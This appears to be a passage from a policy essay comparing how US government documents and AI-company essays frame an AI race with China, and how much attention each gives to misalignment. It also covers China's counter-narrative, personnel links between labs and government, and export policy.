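The American government was making similar arguments before any of the essays appeared. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the commission delivered its final report in March 2021. The report opens with a *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. They pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the great majority of the most advanced chips.

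Schmidt and Work called the contest with China a "values competition" as well as a technological one, because they saw China's use of AI at home as a chilling precedent for anyone who cares about liberty. They asked for perhaps $35 billion to make chips in America and $40 billion for AI research, and expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions. They wrote that this was no time to worry about deficits or the theory of industrial policy. They used the language of an emergency, but the money would still have gone through Congress in the usual way.

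The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* came out in October 2024, less than two weeks after Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". In it, President Biden warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", and that this would harm American security and erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide. His policy statement doesn't name China. He ordered agencies to attract foreign AI talent, speed up permits for data centers and protect AI companies from foreign spies. He also said success would depend on leading the world in norms as well as technology.

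A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, was far blunter. The first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as AI at least as good as humans at every kind of thinking. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be first. He explained that the government would do this through contracts with AI companies. The original Manhattan Project, by contrast, built its own secret cities.

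President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, the plan's main measures are removing regulations, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state laws, and getting government agencies, especially the military, to buy more AI.

The last of these texts created something like a coalition, Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 25 had signed by August 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as competing with China, but the signatories don't mention China. They complain instead of "excessive dependencies", overcapacity and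 unfair dumping in the text that accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Text | What is threatened | By whom | Remedy | Place of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | The free world's survival | CCP, rogue states, uncontrolled AI | Secure laboratories, a lead of about two years, then a deal | A chapter of its own |
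| Altman (2024) | A future with widely shared AI | Authoritarian states and movements | American-led coalition, more infrastructure, better security | None in the choice he offers |
| Amodei (2026) | Humanity and democracy | AI itself, CCP, other governments, AI companies | Chip controls, mandatory tests, limits on governments | One of five main risks |
| NSCAI (2021) | American security, prosperity and liberty | Mainly China, also criminals and terrorists | Federal spending, chip factories, recruitment, allies | A short passage |
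| Biden memorandum (2024) | National security, human rights, democratic norms | Unnamed competitors, misuse, accidents | Talent, computing power, protection from spies, voluntary tests | One item on a list of tests |
| U.S.-China commission (2024) | America's position relative to China | China | A national program to get AGI first | None in the recommendations |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | American dominance in AI | China, regulation at home | Deregulation, data centers, exports | A topic for research |
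| Pax Silica (2025) | Supply chains and prosperity | Unnamed unfair competitors | Trade and investment among partners | None |

Pax Silica resembles Amodei's entente in some ways. It secures the supply chain for its members and has grown by attracting new ones. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, wants it to "outcompete coercive systems without becoming them" (quoted by New India Abroad). That aim is very close to Amodei's rule for how democracies should use AI.

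Pax Silica's members include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). It therefore isn't a coalition of democracies, and sharing chips and data centers within the group can strengthen autocracies too. Its declaration neither requires members to defend each other nor bans AI-powered repression. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes complaints that the pact is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is well placed to do its job. That job is mostly economic, whereas Amodei wants something closer to a military alliance with a bill of rights.

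### What happens to misalignment

Misalignment gets less attention in every state text than from Amodei or Aschenbrenner, although that attention doesn't decline steadily over time.

The NSCAI report devotes only a brief passage of its several hundred pages to more general AI, which is understandable because it was written almost two years before ChatGPT. A January 2021 draft described breakthroughs in more general AI as "decades away" and "in no way guaranteed". The final version recommends that the government watch for such advances and invest in keeping AI aligned with American goals and values, which is more than most governments were saying at the time.

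Biden's memorandum addresses misalignment most clearly. It says that AI could do harm without anyone intending it, and makes the AI Safety Institute, a small government body, responsible for testing new frontier models before release if their developers agree. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", the official term closest to loss of control. That term is milder than Amodei's view of the risk, which he thinks could threaten humanity.

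Misalignment is most completely absent from the recommendations of the U.S.-China commission. The commissioners wanted the United States to hurry to build AI that outthinks people at everything, but they didn't recommend any work on how to control it. They did address product safety elsewhere on the list, asking for an investigation into how reliably China tests the consumer goods and medical devices it exports.

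Trump's Action Plan admits that researchers poorly understand how frontier models work inside, and recommends research on interpreting and controlling them. It says unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Amodei worries about the same problem, but the plan presents it as an obstacle to using AI rather than a possible catastrophe.

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. According to a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, the memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the same item forbids vendors to disable or change a system without federal approval. Given the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, this requirement seems to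 be as much about controlling suppliers as about controlling AI.

Three days before, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary tests of frontier models. The tests assess the models' abilities in cyberattacks and cyberdefense, according to Fudan University (2026). Biden's broader list had also included autonomy. At a Pax Silica event that month, Helberg similarly described the dangers as threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, The National reports.

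Some of these omissions prove little, since nobody expects a pact about minerals and shipping to discuss the inner aims of AI systems. The September 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi to tell each other about AI incidents also shows that the U.S. government can address dangers it shares with China. The U.S.-China commission's failure to mention loss of control is harder to excuse, because it was recommending developing the kind of system that could get out of control.

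One plausible reason officials keep the warning about a rival state but drop the one about AI itself is that security agencies already have budgets, spies and export licenses to use against China, and no comparable tools against a model that deceives its makers. The political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states so rarely treat threats to all of humanity as emergencies, put much of the blame on rivalry between great powers. No one represents humanity as a whole when each government fears mainly for its own nation.

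Dropping misalignment also changes the purpose of the lead. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want a lead partly so that democracies can slow down at the dangerous stage without falling behind. The commission's recommendation includes no dangerous stage and therefore no reason to slow down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, by calling a Chinese victory the "single greatest risk of AI". This makes safety rules look like part of the danger.

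### China's version

China's leaders make much the same argument with the roles reversed. Xi Jinping's doctrine of "comprehensive national security", announced in 2014, puts "political security" first, meaning above all the Communist Party's hold on power. China's 2023 rules for generative AI accordingly forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, published the same year, the Foreign Ministry devoted a section to American "technological hegemony" and accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, and Amodei's coalition would look much like such a group from Beijing. In China's account, American containment threatens the party's rule and China's right to develop, and the remedies are self-reliance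 and control of information. This account leaves some room for misalignment, since the initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and a 2024 Chinese technical framework lists loss of control among future risks.

### Who influenced whom

There is some evidence that the essays led policymakers in Washington to think about AI in terms of survival, and some that Amodei and Aschenbrenner borrowed their arguments from the security establishment.

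The state mostly made these arguments first. The NSCAI draft included a paragraph headed by the claim that the United States must lead a coalition of democracies, almost four years before Amodei proposed the entente. The commissioners also recommended targeted export controls and warned that China might overtake America within a decade. They noted that more than half of advanced democracies use AI surveillance themselves, and wanted "wise restraints" on it. Most of these points also appear in Amodei's June essay.

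Amodei also had help from people who had worked on such policies. At the end of the January essay he thanks Ben Buchanan and Richard Fontaine for comments on drafts, and in June he thanks Fontaine and Jason Matheny.

Buchanan advised the Biden White House on technology and security, and was Biden's special adviser on AI when the October 2024 memorandum appeared. Fontaine worked at the State Department, on the National Security Council staff and for Senator John McCain, and then for years ran the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Matheny directed IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He was one of the 15 commissioners named in NSCAI's *Final Report*, held technology posts in Biden's White House, and became president of RAND in 2022. Amodei credited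 a RAND paper with the word "entente".

Two of these men have also had formal ties to Anthropic. Matheny was one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and left in December 2023, and Fontaine became a trustee in 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Biden's National Security Council staff, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, both later went to work for Anthropic.

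An acknowledgement shows only that someone read a draft, and Fontaine may have disagreed with much of it. But Transformer, citing WIRED, credits Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan, whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, with the key work on the October 2022 chip controls. At least two of the people who read Amodei's draft had therefore already helped put chip controls, his most important policy recommendation, into practice.

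The clearest case that the essays may have influenced government is the U.S.-China commission's Manhattan Project proposal. It came five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government project to build superintelligence, and the commission shared his belief in being first. But nearly everyone who imagines a government building a decisive technology thinks first of the Manhattan Project, and Altman had already used the comparison with American intelligence officials in 2017.

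People from technology companies also helped write the state texts, so the division between laboratories and the state is not sharp. The NSCAI's commissioners included Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Helberg was a member of the U.S.-China commission and an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armies, before he joined the State Department and launched Pax Silica.

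A common origin explains the resemblance better than influence in either direction. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he entered government. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which was worried about the same risks, paid for much of CSET's work, funded RAND, placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation's former chief executive later joined Anthropic. Many of the people who wrote about powerful AI or made policy on it under Biden had been talking to one another for years. Transformer, which describes these links, discloses that the foundation is its main funder.

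Under Trump, a different group took over, with closer ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir and Scale AI. Several of its members reject the idea that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea a harmful distraction. Officials still spoke of a race with China, but the accompanying policy changed considerably.

### Weapon or export

Amodei and the Trump administration differ most over what winning means. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, took it to mean that the world would run on American technology. The government now subsidizes this aim. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* describes a program, open to proposals since April 2026, in which groups of companies offer AI packages to foreign buyers. Federal agencies help with the financing, and diplomats may discourage other countries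 from passing burdensome regulations.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries had signed by August 2026, promises "pro-growth" regulation and discusses joint AI exports. Amodei proposes that the coalition's members coordinate their safety tests, but the statement doesn't ask for any tests.

Amodei does not object to selling AI to allies, but he opposes selling chips to China. He compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because hospitals and universities can use AI chips, while a nuclear weapon has no peaceful use. But it shows how differently he and policymakers see the technology. In June he complained that they treat AI as a matter of trade policy, as they did the internet, when it might reshape geopolitics more than nuclear weapons did.

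The company executive sounds more like a security official than many officials do when he discusses Chinese access to chips. He presents it as a threat to survival, while the government has repeatedly treated it as something to license, restrict and bargain over. The government tightened the rules in November 2026, but Chinese companies could still buy some Nvidia chips with a license.

The government has been more willing to use exceptional measures against Anthropic. In June 2026, according to The National, the Commerce Department forced the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because they might fall into the wrong hands. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), NSPM-11, signed the same month, also directs agencies to guard frontier models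 from foreign adversaries. Aschenbrenner had asked for that kind of protection two years earlier.

The order against Anthropic made no exception for allies. At the Pax Silica meeting on 25 June, Helberg urged partner governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity", while their citizens still could not use two of America's best models. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies and ensuring American dominance were compatible. Even if they are, allied governments would want to know which of their researchers could use American AI and who could end that access.
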